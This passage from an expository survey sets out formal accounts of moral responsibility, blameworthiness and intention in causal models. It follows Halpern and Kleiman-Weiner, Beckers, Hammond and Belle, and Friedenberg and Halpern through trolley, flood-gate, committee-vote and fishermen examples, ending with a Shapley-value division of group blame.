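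Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is reasonable. They compare the case to that of a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. If the army were certain to succeed, the voter would have no blameworthiness for the result, but nobody can be certain of that, so in practice he has some. This conclusion seems easier to accept for a vote than for a poisoning. They also count cause and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility, so they can still describe Jones as an intentional killer. But they don't say how to combine these parts with blameworthiness, so readers who want a verdict on him have to decide that themselves.

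### Should responsibility require causation?

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) considers this result unacceptable when it leaves nobody responsible. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same instant, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither changes the probability of the death, so if responsibility requires an agent to have raised that probability, nobody is responsible for the murder.

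Beckers holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if the act actually caused it and the agent believed that another act would have avoided responsibility. He criticizes a definition that he assembles from Halpern's 2015 account of cause and the requirement that δ be above 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest something close to this definition but never state it as their definition of moral responsibility.

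He also rejects Halpern's account of cause, partly because of a case from Rosenberg and Glymour. In it, a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and any one of the shots would have killed the victim. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only the leader causes the death, because nobody would have fired without him, while each follower's shot was unnecessary. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable.

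Beckers's own definition develops the legal scholar Richard Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). An act is a direct NESS cause if it belongs to a set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome whatever else happens, and that set would not guarantee the outcome without the act. An indirect cause is linked to the outcome by a chain of direct causes. Beckers adds the counterfactual condition that at least one alternative act would not have produced the outcome along the same causal path or any part of it. On this account, each follower's shot is a cause because it was enough by itself to kill the victim. Ana's shut gate is also a cause because it guarantees a flood whatever Ben does. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the shut gate is only part of a cause.

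With causation defined in this way, an agent who performs a is responsible for φ if a caused φ and there was an alternative a′ for which, by the agent's own probabilities, one of the following holds:

- φ was more likely under a than under a′.
- φ was equally likely under both, but a was more likely to cause it than a′.

The second clause applies to the assassins because each could have refrained from shooting without making the death more likely, and then he would not have caused it.

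An earlier account by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees puts the probability of causing the outcome first. Beckers argues against this with the example of a bomb that has two switches and three detonators. One detonator works if only switch 1 is on, another if only switch 2 is on, and a third whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin thinks it 0.6 likely that his colleague will turn on switch 1, and he turns on switch 2, which makes an explosion certain. His act causes the explosion only if his colleague does nothing, which has probability 0.4. Had he left switch 2 off, the bomb would have exploded with probability 0.6, and in every such case leaving it off would have counted as a cause, because the first detonator works only when switch 2 is off. Turning the switch on therefore minimised his chance of causing the explosion but raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. An account that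 puts the probability of causing the outcome first would wrongly excuse him for this.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, different from Chockler and Halpern's. It is 0 if the agent is not responsible. Otherwise we take the alternative a″ that would have made the outcome least likely, choosing among ties the one least likely to cause it, and compute

d = [Pr(φ under a) − Pr(φ under a″)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes φ) − Pr(a″ causes φ))

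where α is the weight on causing the outcome as opposed to making it likelier. For Ana the first bracket is 0.1. Leaving her gate shut was certain to cause a flood and opening it certain not to, so the second difference is 1 and d = 0.1 + α. Beckers does not fix α. If Ana had been certain that Ben would leave his gate shut, her degree would have been α, where blameworthiness gives 0. Like expected responsibility, then, his measure counts something for the case in which she could not have helped.

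Beckers gives the more natural verdicts about the assassins and the obedient gang. He can also hold Jones responsible for Smith's death even if Jones knew all about Black. Smith would have been no less likely to die if Jones had withheld the poison, but on Beckers's definition, withholding it would not have caused the death.

Ana's case is less favourable to Beckers. If she knows that Ben's gate will stay shut, opening hers takes effort and saves nobody, yet he counts her as responsible for the flood because she left it shut. The assassins, by contrast, lose nothing by holding their fire. Beckers could reply that responsibility is weaker than blame, and that the effort or loss an act involves belongs in a later definition of blame, since he deliberately leaves it out. That seems fair, but then much of his disagreement with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner is about what the number is for. An agent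 deciding what to do needs to know what difference each act would make, while someone deciding whom to punish also wants to know who caused the harm.

The accounts also differ about luck. Suppose two assassins shoot at the same victim, and the first bullet kills him and makes him collapse, so the second misses. For Beckers, the slower assassin is not responsible for the death, though his act is still blameworthy. On the forward-looking measure, both assassins are equally blameworthy for the death if they had the same beliefs. Psychological work by Fiery Cushman, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite, suggests that people make both kinds of judgment. They judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but decide how much to punish it partly by what actually happened.

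The two accounts agree on one experimental finding. Kirfel and Lagnado found that when either of two acts is enough for an outcome, people hold an agent who acted typically more responsible than one who acted out of character. When the outcome needs both acts, the pattern reverses. Beckers explains this by what each agent could expect of the other. Suppose that a reliable assassin and one who almost always loses his nerve both shoot, each knowing the other's habits, and that either shot is enough to kill. If the reliable one gives his partner a 0.1 chance of firing, his shot raises the probability of death by 0.9. If the nervous one gives the reliable one a 0.9 chance, his shot raises it by only 0.1. This part of Beckers's measure is the same as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ, so the experiment doesn't favour his account over theirs.

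### Learning the models from data

In all these examples, the probabilities and utilities are given. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, tried to learn them from records of decisions and use them to compute Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness.

Their program learns a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, a tree-like structure that stores a probability distribution over yes-or-no variables describing the context, the decisions and the outcomes. A user can add logical constraints, for example that nobody is on both tracks at once, and the diagram gives impossible combinations probability 0. This saves a great deal of work, since in the three experiments the constraints left 52 possible combinations out of 4,096, 4,800 out of about 2 million, and 180 out of about 8 million.

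An outcome can follow an act without being caused by it, as the siren at the flood gates illustrated. Hammond and Belle therefore assume that the recorded context includes everything that influences the decision, which lets them estimate the effect of an act within each context and average over the contexts. If an unrecorded factor like the siren had prompted both the decision and the outcome, the blameworthiness figures would be wrong, and the error would not be detectable from the data.

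They also need utilities, which they can infer from choices by assuming that people choose an option in proportion to its expected utility. They define an act's cost as its whole effect on expected utility, including effects on other people, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had in mind burdens such as effort and danger. For Ana, opening costs 2 in effort but lowers the expected loss from a flood by 1. Under the broader definition, the extra cost would be 1 instead of 2, and with N = 10 her blameworthiness would be 0.09 instead of 0.08.

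Hammond and Belle had no human ratings of blame to compare with their scores, so they checked that the scores were 0 where nobody should be to blame and higher where one would expect more blame. The first test used 100,000 artificial records of decisions about diagnosing and treating lung cancer. The program recovered the strategy behind the records well. It gave the decision to skip a risky diagnostic operation a blameworthiness of 0 for a death during diagnosis, which is right, since skipping the operation can only make such a death less likely.

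In another test, they surveyed people about variants of the trolley problem in which the decider could do nothing, flip a switch, push someone onto the track or jump in front of the train. The survey drew only 360 responses across 30 scenarios. In every scenario, most respondents chose the option the program considered most likely. The blameworthiness scores also changed in sensible directions. When the probability that the decider's family was on the side track rose from 0.3 to 0.6, blameworthiness for killing the family by flipping the switch rose from 0.264 to 0.554. Blameworthiness for letting 100 people die on the main track by doing nothing fell from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving them now carried a greater risk to the family.

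The learned utilities in this test closely matched how often each character survived in the survey. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, as Hammond and Belle partly acknowledge, because the program inferred the utilities from the same choices that determined who survived.

The remaining test used records of more than 1,000 people playing a game in which they assigned tasks to virtual workers. The players had reported how happy they were with the results, so here Hammond and Belle could check the assumption that people choose in proportion to expected utility. They found no obvious positive relation between how often players used a strategy and how happy it left them. They suggest that the players had too little practice to find the better strategies, misreported what they did, or had little influence on the result, and they still consider the assumption plausible. But the utilities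 the program learned were almost identical to the frequencies of the outcomes, so they are weak evidence of what the players wanted.

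## Intention for a single agent, 2015 to 2018

Hammond and Belle's program infers what people want from what they choose. We infer what someone intended in a similar way, but knowing what the person wants is not enough, because most acts have effects that the agent foresees but isn't trying to bring about. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), you raise your hand and hit somebody who is getting up from her chair. People may blame you more if you raised it to hit her than if you raised it because you were eager to answer a question.

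Someone who diverts the trolley has the same degree of blameworthiness for the one death whether he did it to save the five or to kill the one. The formal definitions of intention start from the idea that an agent acts for the sake of an effect if the agent would have done something else had the act made no difference to that effect.

### Influence diagrams and the 2015 experiment

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with nodes for states of the world, the agent's decisions and utilities. In the trolley problem, the decision to throw the switch determines the track, the track determines whom the trolley hits, and that determines who dies. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility. Each life has a utility of 1, and departing from the default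 of doing nothing reduces utility slightly.

An intention is a smallest set of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy, together with the values the agent foresees for them. If we remove the nodes for the man on the side track, throwing the switch is still best, so his death is a side effect. The agent intends to save the five, because he would have no reason to throw the switch if we removed their nodes.

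A policy can cover several decisions, so the account can handle plans. Suppose one person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty third track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, so it seems permissible only if the agent also intends to throw the second. The model includes that later act in the intention.

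Observers rarely know an agent's desires, so the model assigns them prior probabilities, with a small chance that the agent wants people dead and a roughly even chance that the agent values loved ones more than strangers. Each combination of desires has its own best policy and intention. After seeing the act, the observer uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the agent intended harm. The model's permissibility score gives this probability a weight of 0.8 and the number of lives saved minus the number lost a weight of 0.2.

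Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model with 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants read stories in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in eleven combinations. Participants answered three yes-or-no questions: whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank threw it in order to kill whoever was on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank probably believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should.

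People found the act more permissible the more lives Hank saved and the fewer he took, and less permissible when he killed the brother rather than a stranger. In every combination, they were more willing to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. The model fitted the average answers with R = 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

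The fit is good, but it provides little evidence about the difference between a means and a side effect. All eleven dilemmas used the ordinary side track, where killing the one never helps to save the others. The dilemmas differed in who was on the tracks, so the experiment mainly tested how people infer desires. For a case in which the victim's body stops the trolley, the paper relied on an earlier finding by John Mikhail, and it had no data on the case with two switches.

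Participants were most inclined to say that Hank meant to kill when throwing the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when his brother was the victim. In the model, this is because such an act is hard to explain unless Hank wanted someone dead. But disapproval of Hank could have produced much the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes research by Joshua Knobe in which people more readily called an effect intentional when they disapproved of it.

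### Intending an act

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner applied the idea to causal models and split it into three definitions. Under the first, which concerns the act itself, an agent who performed an act *a* intended to perform it if at least one other act was available and none had a higher expected utility.

The requirement that the agent have an alternative excludes cases such as an epileptic's seizure. It also covers a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber is holding a companion on a rope. It occurs to him that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not intend to let go. This is plausible, but the verdict depends on which acts the modeller lists as available. Likewise, someone who obeys an order at gunpoint acts intentionally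 only if the modeller lists refusing and being shot as an option.

The first definition also deals with a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis thinks it very unlikely that the pedestrian is his uncle, so given his beliefs, running the pedestrian over is worse than not doing so. Under the definition, he therefore does not intend to run the pedestrian over, even though he wants his uncle dead.

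A drawback of this definition is that nobody can intentionally do what they think is worse. Someone who has another drink against her better judgment did not, under this definition, intend to have it, unless we revise her utilities so that drinking ranks highest.

### Intending to affect a variable

The second definition concerns the variables that an agent acts in order to affect. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of act a, averaged over the agent's epistemic state. Write EU(a′, O as under a) for the expected utility of doing a′ instead while an intervention gives the variables O, in each causal setting, the values that a would have given them. The test is whether, for some alternative a′,

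EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O as under a)

If this holds, then once the agent has the effect of a on O anyway, some other act is at least as good.

Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. If the bomb is sure to kill both and carries a one-in-ten risk of jail, planting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to him. If Rufus would die anyway, not planting the bomb is worth 100, which is more than 80, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella would die anyway, not planting it is worth 0, which is less than 80, so he does not intend to affect whether she dies. By itself, this test fails when an agent has two reasons for acting.

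Now suppose Louis gains 50 from each death. If only Rufus's death is fixed, not planting the bomb is worth just 50, and the same is true if only Sibella's is fixed. The simple test would imply that Louis intends neither death, even though he wants both. If both deaths are fixed, not planting the bomb is worth 100, which is more than 80. The definition therefore allows O to be part of a larger set.

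Larger sets bring in side effects, however. When Louis cares only about Rufus, fixing both deaths also makes it pointless to plant the bomb, and Sibella's death would count as intended. To prevent this, the definition requires the set to be as small as possible. In full, an agent intends to affect O by doing a, relative to a reference set REF(a) of alternative acts, if some set of variables O′ contains O and meets two conditions:

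- EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ as under a) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
- No smaller part of O′, including the empty set, meets the first condition.

If Louis cares only about Rufus's death, that death passes the test alone, so the pair of deaths is not minimal and Louis does not intend to affect Sibella's. If he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, neither death passes alone, so the pair is minimal and he intends to affect both.

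Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that, in the worst case, determining what an agent intends is as hard as finding actual causes. They expect it to be manageable in practice, because usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent.

### Compared with what?

The obvious reference set is every other available act, and the account based on influence diagrams used it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which this set gives the wrong result. Daniel, a philanthropist, gets 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each has an overhead of 1, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6, while doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses the first, and it seems clear that he wants to help both schools and clinics.

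If we fix the 5 schools, switching to the second programme gives Daniel 5 schools and 5 clinics, worth 9 after the overhead. That is more than the 8 he gets from the programme he chose, so the schools pass the test alone. If we fix the 4 clinics, the best alternative is worth only 5. The definition therefore implies that he intends to affect the schools but not the clinics. If doing nothing is the only alternative, fixing the schools gives 5, fixing the clinics gives 4, and fixing both gives 9. Only the pair passes in this case, so the definition implies that Daniel intends to support both.

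In another example, comparing the act only with doing nothing misses one of the agent's intentions. An agent can save Tom and Jim, which will ruin his new shoes, or save George, which won't, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of any rescue. Saving Tom and Jim is therefore worth 8.5 and saving George 9, so he saves George. If the act is compared only with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, because his shoes would be just as safe if he did nothing. If the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to spare his shoes, because if they were safe in any case, saving two people would be worth 19, more than saving George.

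So a wide reference set gives the wrong answer about Daniel, and a narrow one is too lenient on the man with the shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the acts that would be appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the default act and the act society regards as moral. They admit that people may disagree about which acts these are.

A third example makes this freedom look less arbitrary. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, or no job. Compared with no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. "Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take that job?" are different questions, and both answers are true. But a person on trial for causing harm wants a single answer to whether he intended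 it, and the definition does not specify which comparison the court should make.

### Intending an outcome

Suppose a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else can save him, and the patient dies. The surgeon acted in order to affect whether the patient lived, but she hardly intended him to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore need a third definition, for particular values of a variable. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if:

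- the agent intends to affect O by doing a;
- the agent thinks it possible that a will lead to O = o;
- of all the values of O that the agent thinks a could produce, o has the highest expected utility.

The surgeon thus intends the patient's survival. The outcome need not actually occur, so the definition covers failed attempts.

The requirement that o be the best value is too strong. It implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5,000,000 jackpot, though we would say he hopes to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that "hopes" is the better word when success is unlikely, and that a smaller prize might satisfy him too. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the best outcome may come about in a way the agent cannot influence, and the outcome that motivated the act may be only second best.

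### The trolley, the loop and the student

The definitions give the expected answer in the ordinary trolley problem. If each death is worth −1 to the agent, pulling the lever is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5. If we fix the survival of the five, doing nothing is worth 0, which is better than pulling the lever, so he intends to save them. If we fix the death of the one, doing nothing is worth −6 because all six die. Pulling the lever is still better, so he does not intend the man's death.

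In Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop variant, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if hitting the man on the loop didn't stop it. People tend to judge pulling the lever less permissible here, although the same number of people die. One common explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when it would not permit causing the same harm as a means to that end.

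Suppose the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, his death and the trolley stopping, and that the hit causes the other two. If we fix the hit and leave the lever alone, the man dies and the five live, which is worth −1, the same as pulling the lever. The agent therefore intends the trolley to hit the man. If we fix only his death, the trolley does not stop and all six die, which is worth −6, so the agent does not intend his death. The 2015 model leads to the same conclusions.

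But a modeller might use a single variable for the man's being hit and killed, and let his death stop the trolley. In this model, fixing his death saves the five even if the agent doesn't pull the lever, so the agent intends to kill him, although the events on the tracks and the agent's utilities are the same as before.

Beckers suggested another awkward case. Studying for an exam lowers a student's utility by 1, but it gets her good grades, worth 10, and the grades get her a job, also worth 10. Studying is worth 19 in all. If we fix the job, not studying is worth only 10, so the job alone does not pass the test. If we fix the grades, she also gets the job and not studying is worth 20, so the grades alone pass. Any set that adds the job is then too large, and under this test the student does not intend to get a job.

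Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the answer they want by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her and assigning the 10 units to it. Studying becomes pointless if the accomplishment and the job are both fixed, but not if only one is. With this change, she intends to get the job as well as the grades.

### Is dependence on the model a fault?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that intention, like causation and blameworthiness, is "very much model dependent". For the loop, they suggest using the single variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. On this view, the right model is the agent's own picture of the situation. Ward and colleagues call this the standard reading when the question is what an agent intends, and *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) likewise holds that we can understand an agent's intention only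 by referring to the agent's own causal model. Chisholm's story supports this view. Louis gets what he wanted in a model where the pedestrian and the uncle are the same person, but that was not his model when he was driving.

So intention does depend in part on the model, because two people who understand a lever differently can pull it with different intentions. The student's case, however, seems to show a fault in the definition. We can add a variable for her sense of accomplishment without her thinking any differently about her future. She wanted the job all along, and the first model fails to show this only because fixing her grades also settles whether she gets the job, so the job is never tested separately.

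The loop case is harder because almost anyone can imagine the man being hit and surviving. If the agent's own picture determines which model is right, the model with separate variables will nearly always be right, and hardly anyone who pulls the lever will intend to kill him. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. As Neil Delaney puts it in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, what looks like a directly intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect with close ties to a foreseen bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution.

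The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something so that their involvement furthers his purpose. The man on the loop is involved in this way, however we divide up the variables, and the man on the ordinary side track is not, so Quinn's distinction fits the intuition that the loop is worse. But it is no longer a test of whether the agent intended the harm, and Quinn himself conceded that in some of the cases it condemns, the harm is arguably not intentional.

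Courts face the same difficulty with defendants who deny intending the worst effects of what they did. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) uses an example from the Law Commission for England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, the deaths −20, and the shopping trip he would otherwise take 1. Planting the bomb is then worth 80. Going shopping would be worth 101 if the payout happened anyway and 81 if the explosion did, but −19 if only the deaths did. He therefore intends the payout and the explosion, and the deaths are a side effect.

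This verdict depends on the wording of the minimality condition. Ashton restates it so that only smaller sets containing the variable being tested can rule out a larger one. Taken literally, that would make the deaths intended, because the deaths and the payout pass together but the deaths alone do not. The original wording avoids this because the payout passes on its own.

Under the doctrine of oblique intent in England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death he did not aim at if it was virtually certain to result from his act and he knew this. Ashton turns this into a definition with a threshold C, such as 0.99. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above C, given either the act or that the agent gets what he intended. Under the second condition, a bomber can obliquely intend the deaths an explosion would almost certainly cause, even if his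 bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding.

Under this definition it matters much less whether hitting and killing are separate variables, because the man on the loop is virtually certain to die. The man on the ordinary side track is also virtually certain to die, so oblique intent cannot explain why people think the loop is worse.

### What Ana intended

Ana has only two acts, so the reference set for leaving her gate shut must consist of opening it. Leaving it shut has an expected utility of −10 and opening it −11, so by the first definition she intended to leave it shut. For the second, we add a variable for her effort, which is 1 if she opens the gate and 0 if she does not. The question is whether opening becomes at least as good as −10 once we fix some effect of leaving the gate shut:

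| What we fix | Expected utility of opening | At least −10? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −11 | No |
| Her effort, at 0 | −9 | Yes |
| The flood, at 1 | −12 | No |
| Both | −10 | Yes |

If opening the gate took no effort, she would open it, so she intends to spare herself the effort. Fixing the flood makes opening worse, since she would turn the wheel without preventing it. Fixing both the effort and the flood passes the test, but fixing the effort alone already does, so the flood is not part of a minimal set and she does not intend it. Ben's gate does not depend on hers in this model, so she cannot intend anything about it.

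If Ana instead has a grudge against the valley and would gain 5 from a flood, leaving the gate shut is worth 5 and opening it 2.5. Opening is worth 4.5 with her effort fixed at 0, 3 with the flood fixed, and 5 with both fixed. Only fixing both makes opening worth as much as leaving the gate shut, so she intends both to spare herself the effort and to flood the valley. Her blameworthiness is still 0.08, because her beliefs and the cost of opening have not changed, yet most people would judge her much more harshly than the first Ana. This is a good reason to keep intention as a separate part of moral responsibility.

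The result is stranger if the original Ana has more confidence in Ben. If she thinks there is a 0.2 probability that he will open, her two acts are equally good. The empty set then passes the test, so she intends to affect nothing. Above 0.2, opening is better given her beliefs and utilities, and leaving the gate shut is no longer an intended act. Her blameworthiness rises with that probability, so under the definitions she intended nothing in exactly the cases where she is most to blame. A defender would say that if she left the gate shut anyway, we must have her utilities wrong.

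By Ashton's definition, Ana in the original example obliquely intends the flood, because leaving her gate shut makes it certain. But his threshold does not compare her act with any alternative. If she were sure that Ben would do nothing, a flood would be certain whatever she did, and she would still obliquely intend it. The definition would avoid this result if it also required that another act would have made the flood less likely, so that δ is above 0.

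## Blame for groups and its division, 2019

A hundred fishermen live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. They all overfish, and the fish die.

Under the single-agent definition, each fisherman is hardly to blame, even though the lake would still have fish if they had all held back. One fisherman's restraint would have made a difference only if exactly nine others had overfished. If he thinks that each of the others will overfish with probability 0.2, independently, the probability of exactly nine is about 0.002, so his blameworthiness is at most 0.002. It is even smaller if he thinks the others are more likely to overfish.

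Judging agents by the beliefs they ought to have had, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could with the drunk driver, doesn't help with the fishermen, because their beliefs were correct. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) instead defines blameworthiness for the group and then divides it among the members. Finding individuals responsible for what a group did is known as the "problem of many hands", a term from Dennis Thompson. Ibo van de Poel and others had earlier treated parts of this problem in a logic without probabilities, which could not represent how likely and how costly different choices were.

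### What a group could have done

A group can't simply decide that its members will take less. Somebody has to arrange it, perhaps by lobbying politicians for a cap on the catch or by installing sensors that record what each person takes. A causal model could in principle include all these efforts and their chances of success, but Friedenberg and Halpern think building one may be prohibitively difficult.

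They compare epistemic states instead. One describes the situation as it was, and the others describe what it might have been after an attempt to coordinate. For example, sensors might lower each fisherman's probability of overfishing. These probabilities give a new distribution over the settings of the original model, and the modeller assigns it a cost. This includes the cost of the sensors and the expected cost to the members of the way they would then fish. The new distribution can also capture side effects, such as pollution from a boat trip that would make the fishermen feel more responsible for the lake.

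Let G be a group, E the epistemic state that describes the situation as it was, and E′ one that G could have brought about at a finite cost c(G, E′). The group's degree of blameworthiness for φ relative to E′ is

gb(G, E, E′, φ) = max(0, Pr_E(φ) − Pr_E′(φ)) × (N − max(c(G, E′) − c(G, E), 0)) / N

The group's overall degree of blameworthiness is the maximum over all such E′. This is the single-agent formula with epistemic states in place of acts. If no two fishermen speak the same language, every useful E′ has a very high cost and the group's degree is close to 0. If a low-cost system of fines would have worked, the degree is close to 1. The degree depends only on what the fishermen could have done and at what cost, not on whether they would have wanted to pay for fines or lobbying.

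Friedenberg and Halpern also require that a group be at least as blameworthy as any smaller group inside it, because the smaller group could have done the same things as part of the larger one. This does not hold automatically, because a group's costs include the cost to its members of what they do. Suppose a few powerful fishermen could have fined everyone else for overfishing. The cost to those few would only be that of running the system, but the cost to all hundred would also include the catch that the rest gave up. The whole group could then be less blameworthy than the few, so the modeller has to choose costs that rule this out.

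In the flood gates example, let the cost of coordination be 3 and N = 10, and ignore the effort of opening the gates. Ana's gate was shut, so a flood was certain. Ana and Ben could have agreed to open both gates, which would have cut the probability of a flood from 1 to 0, so the pair's blameworthiness is 1 × (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7. Alone, Ana could only have opened her own gate, so her blameworthiness is the single-agent value of 0.1. Ben's blameworthiness alone is 0, because opening his gate would have changed nothing while hers was shut.

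### Dividing the total

Friedenberg and Halpern want the division of a group's blame to satisfy three axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the agents makes no difference to their shares.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If an agent adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in another, her share is at least as large in the first scenario.

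Efficiency applies only to the full set of agents. Five fishermen who could have achieved nothing by themselves have a group blame of 0, but each can still have a share of the blame assigned to all hundred.

These axioms leave only one division for the gates. Ben adds 0 when he is alone and 0.6 when he joins Ana. Another pair of keepers might have a joint blameworthiness of 0.6, with neither able to do anything alone. By symmetry and efficiency, they would each get a share of 0.3. Each of them also adds 0 alone and 0.6 when joining the other, as Ben does, so by strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, Ben's share is 0.3 too. Efficiency then gives Ana the remaining 0.4.

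Peyton Young proved in 1985 that, for any number of agents, only one rule satisfies all three axioms. The rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It imagines the agents joining the group one at a time and averages what each adds over all possible orders. If Ana joins first she adds 0.1, and if she joins second she adds 0.7, which gives an average of 0.4. For M agents, the share of agent j is

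share(j) = Σ [(|G| − 1)! × (M − |G|)! / M!] × [gb(G) − gb(G without j)]

where the sum covers every group G that contains j, |G| is the number of its members, and gb(G) is its overall blameworthiness. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which j joins just after the other members of G.

This removes the awkward result that neither keeper is blameworthy if each expects the other to do nothing. If Ana were sure that Ben's gate would stay shut, the pair's figure would still be 0.7, and each keeper's share would be 0.35.

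If coordination were free, Ana's share would be 0.55, which is also her expected responsibility. Both measures give half weight to the case in which Ben leaves his gate shut. The two measures differ in larger groups. In an 11–0 election, each voter's degree of responsibility for the result is 1/6, but the Shapley value gives each voter a share of 1/11 if coordination was free.

### A committee of seven

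In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, seven members vote on a bill that needs four votes to pass. They all agree it would be better for the bill to pass, but members can have reasons to vote no, such as the opinions of their constituents. Members 1 to 5 vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1 believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She thought that any n members could raise everyone else's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n. Changing her own vote would have cost a further 2,000. The other members' beliefs or votes differ from hers in one respect each:

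| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Member's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds 3n points instead of 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150n instead of 100n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | The others start at 40% instead of 60% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

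Friedenberg and Halpern do not state N, but N = 5,000 reproduces their figures. By member 1's beliefs, the committee's best plan was for all seven to apply pressure while she still voted no. This would have raised the chance of passing by 0.453 at a cost of 700, which gives a total of 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390. Member 2's beliefs give the same total, because the plan does not involve changing her vote and so does not depend on what that would cost. This cost does matter in small groups, where changing a vote is the most useful action available. Member 2 could have changed her vote at lower cost, so her share of the blame is larger.

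Member 3's figures are harder to understand at first. She thought that pressure would work less well, so the committee could have done less and its blameworthiness falls from 0.390 to 0.317. Her own share nevertheless rises from 0.073 to 0.079. With N = 5,000, members 1 and 3 add the following amounts to groups of different sizes:

| Others already in the group | Member 1 adds | Member 3 adds |
|---|---|---|
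| 0 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| **Average** | **0.073** | **0.079** |

Member 1 believed that pressure from the other six would already have given the bill a 98% chance of passing, so she could have added little. Member 3 believed the chance would have been only 88%, so a seventh person could have added more. Member 3 also believed that, in a group of two, the other person's pressure achieves less than member 1 supposed, which makes member 3's own vote more valuable. Member 3 adds less than member 1 in two of the seven rows, but these losses are smaller than the gains in the rest.

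Member 5 was more pessimistic about the vote, so pressure could have achieved more, and her share of the blame is larger. Friedenberg and Halpern note that if she had been pessimistic enough, her share would have been smaller, because pressure would have been unlikely to save the bill. Member 6 voted for the bill, and her share of 0.022 is one seventh of the blame for not pressing the others.

### A fixed amount of blame

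Because a group's blameworthiness is never above 1, efficiency limits its members' total blame to the most that one person acting alone can have. The hundred fishermen are alike, so each has a share of at most 0.01. Friedenberg and Halpern began by objecting that each fisherman's blameworthiness was almost 0, and each fisherman's share is still almost 0 after the division. Their definition does better for the group, whose blameworthiness can be close to 1.

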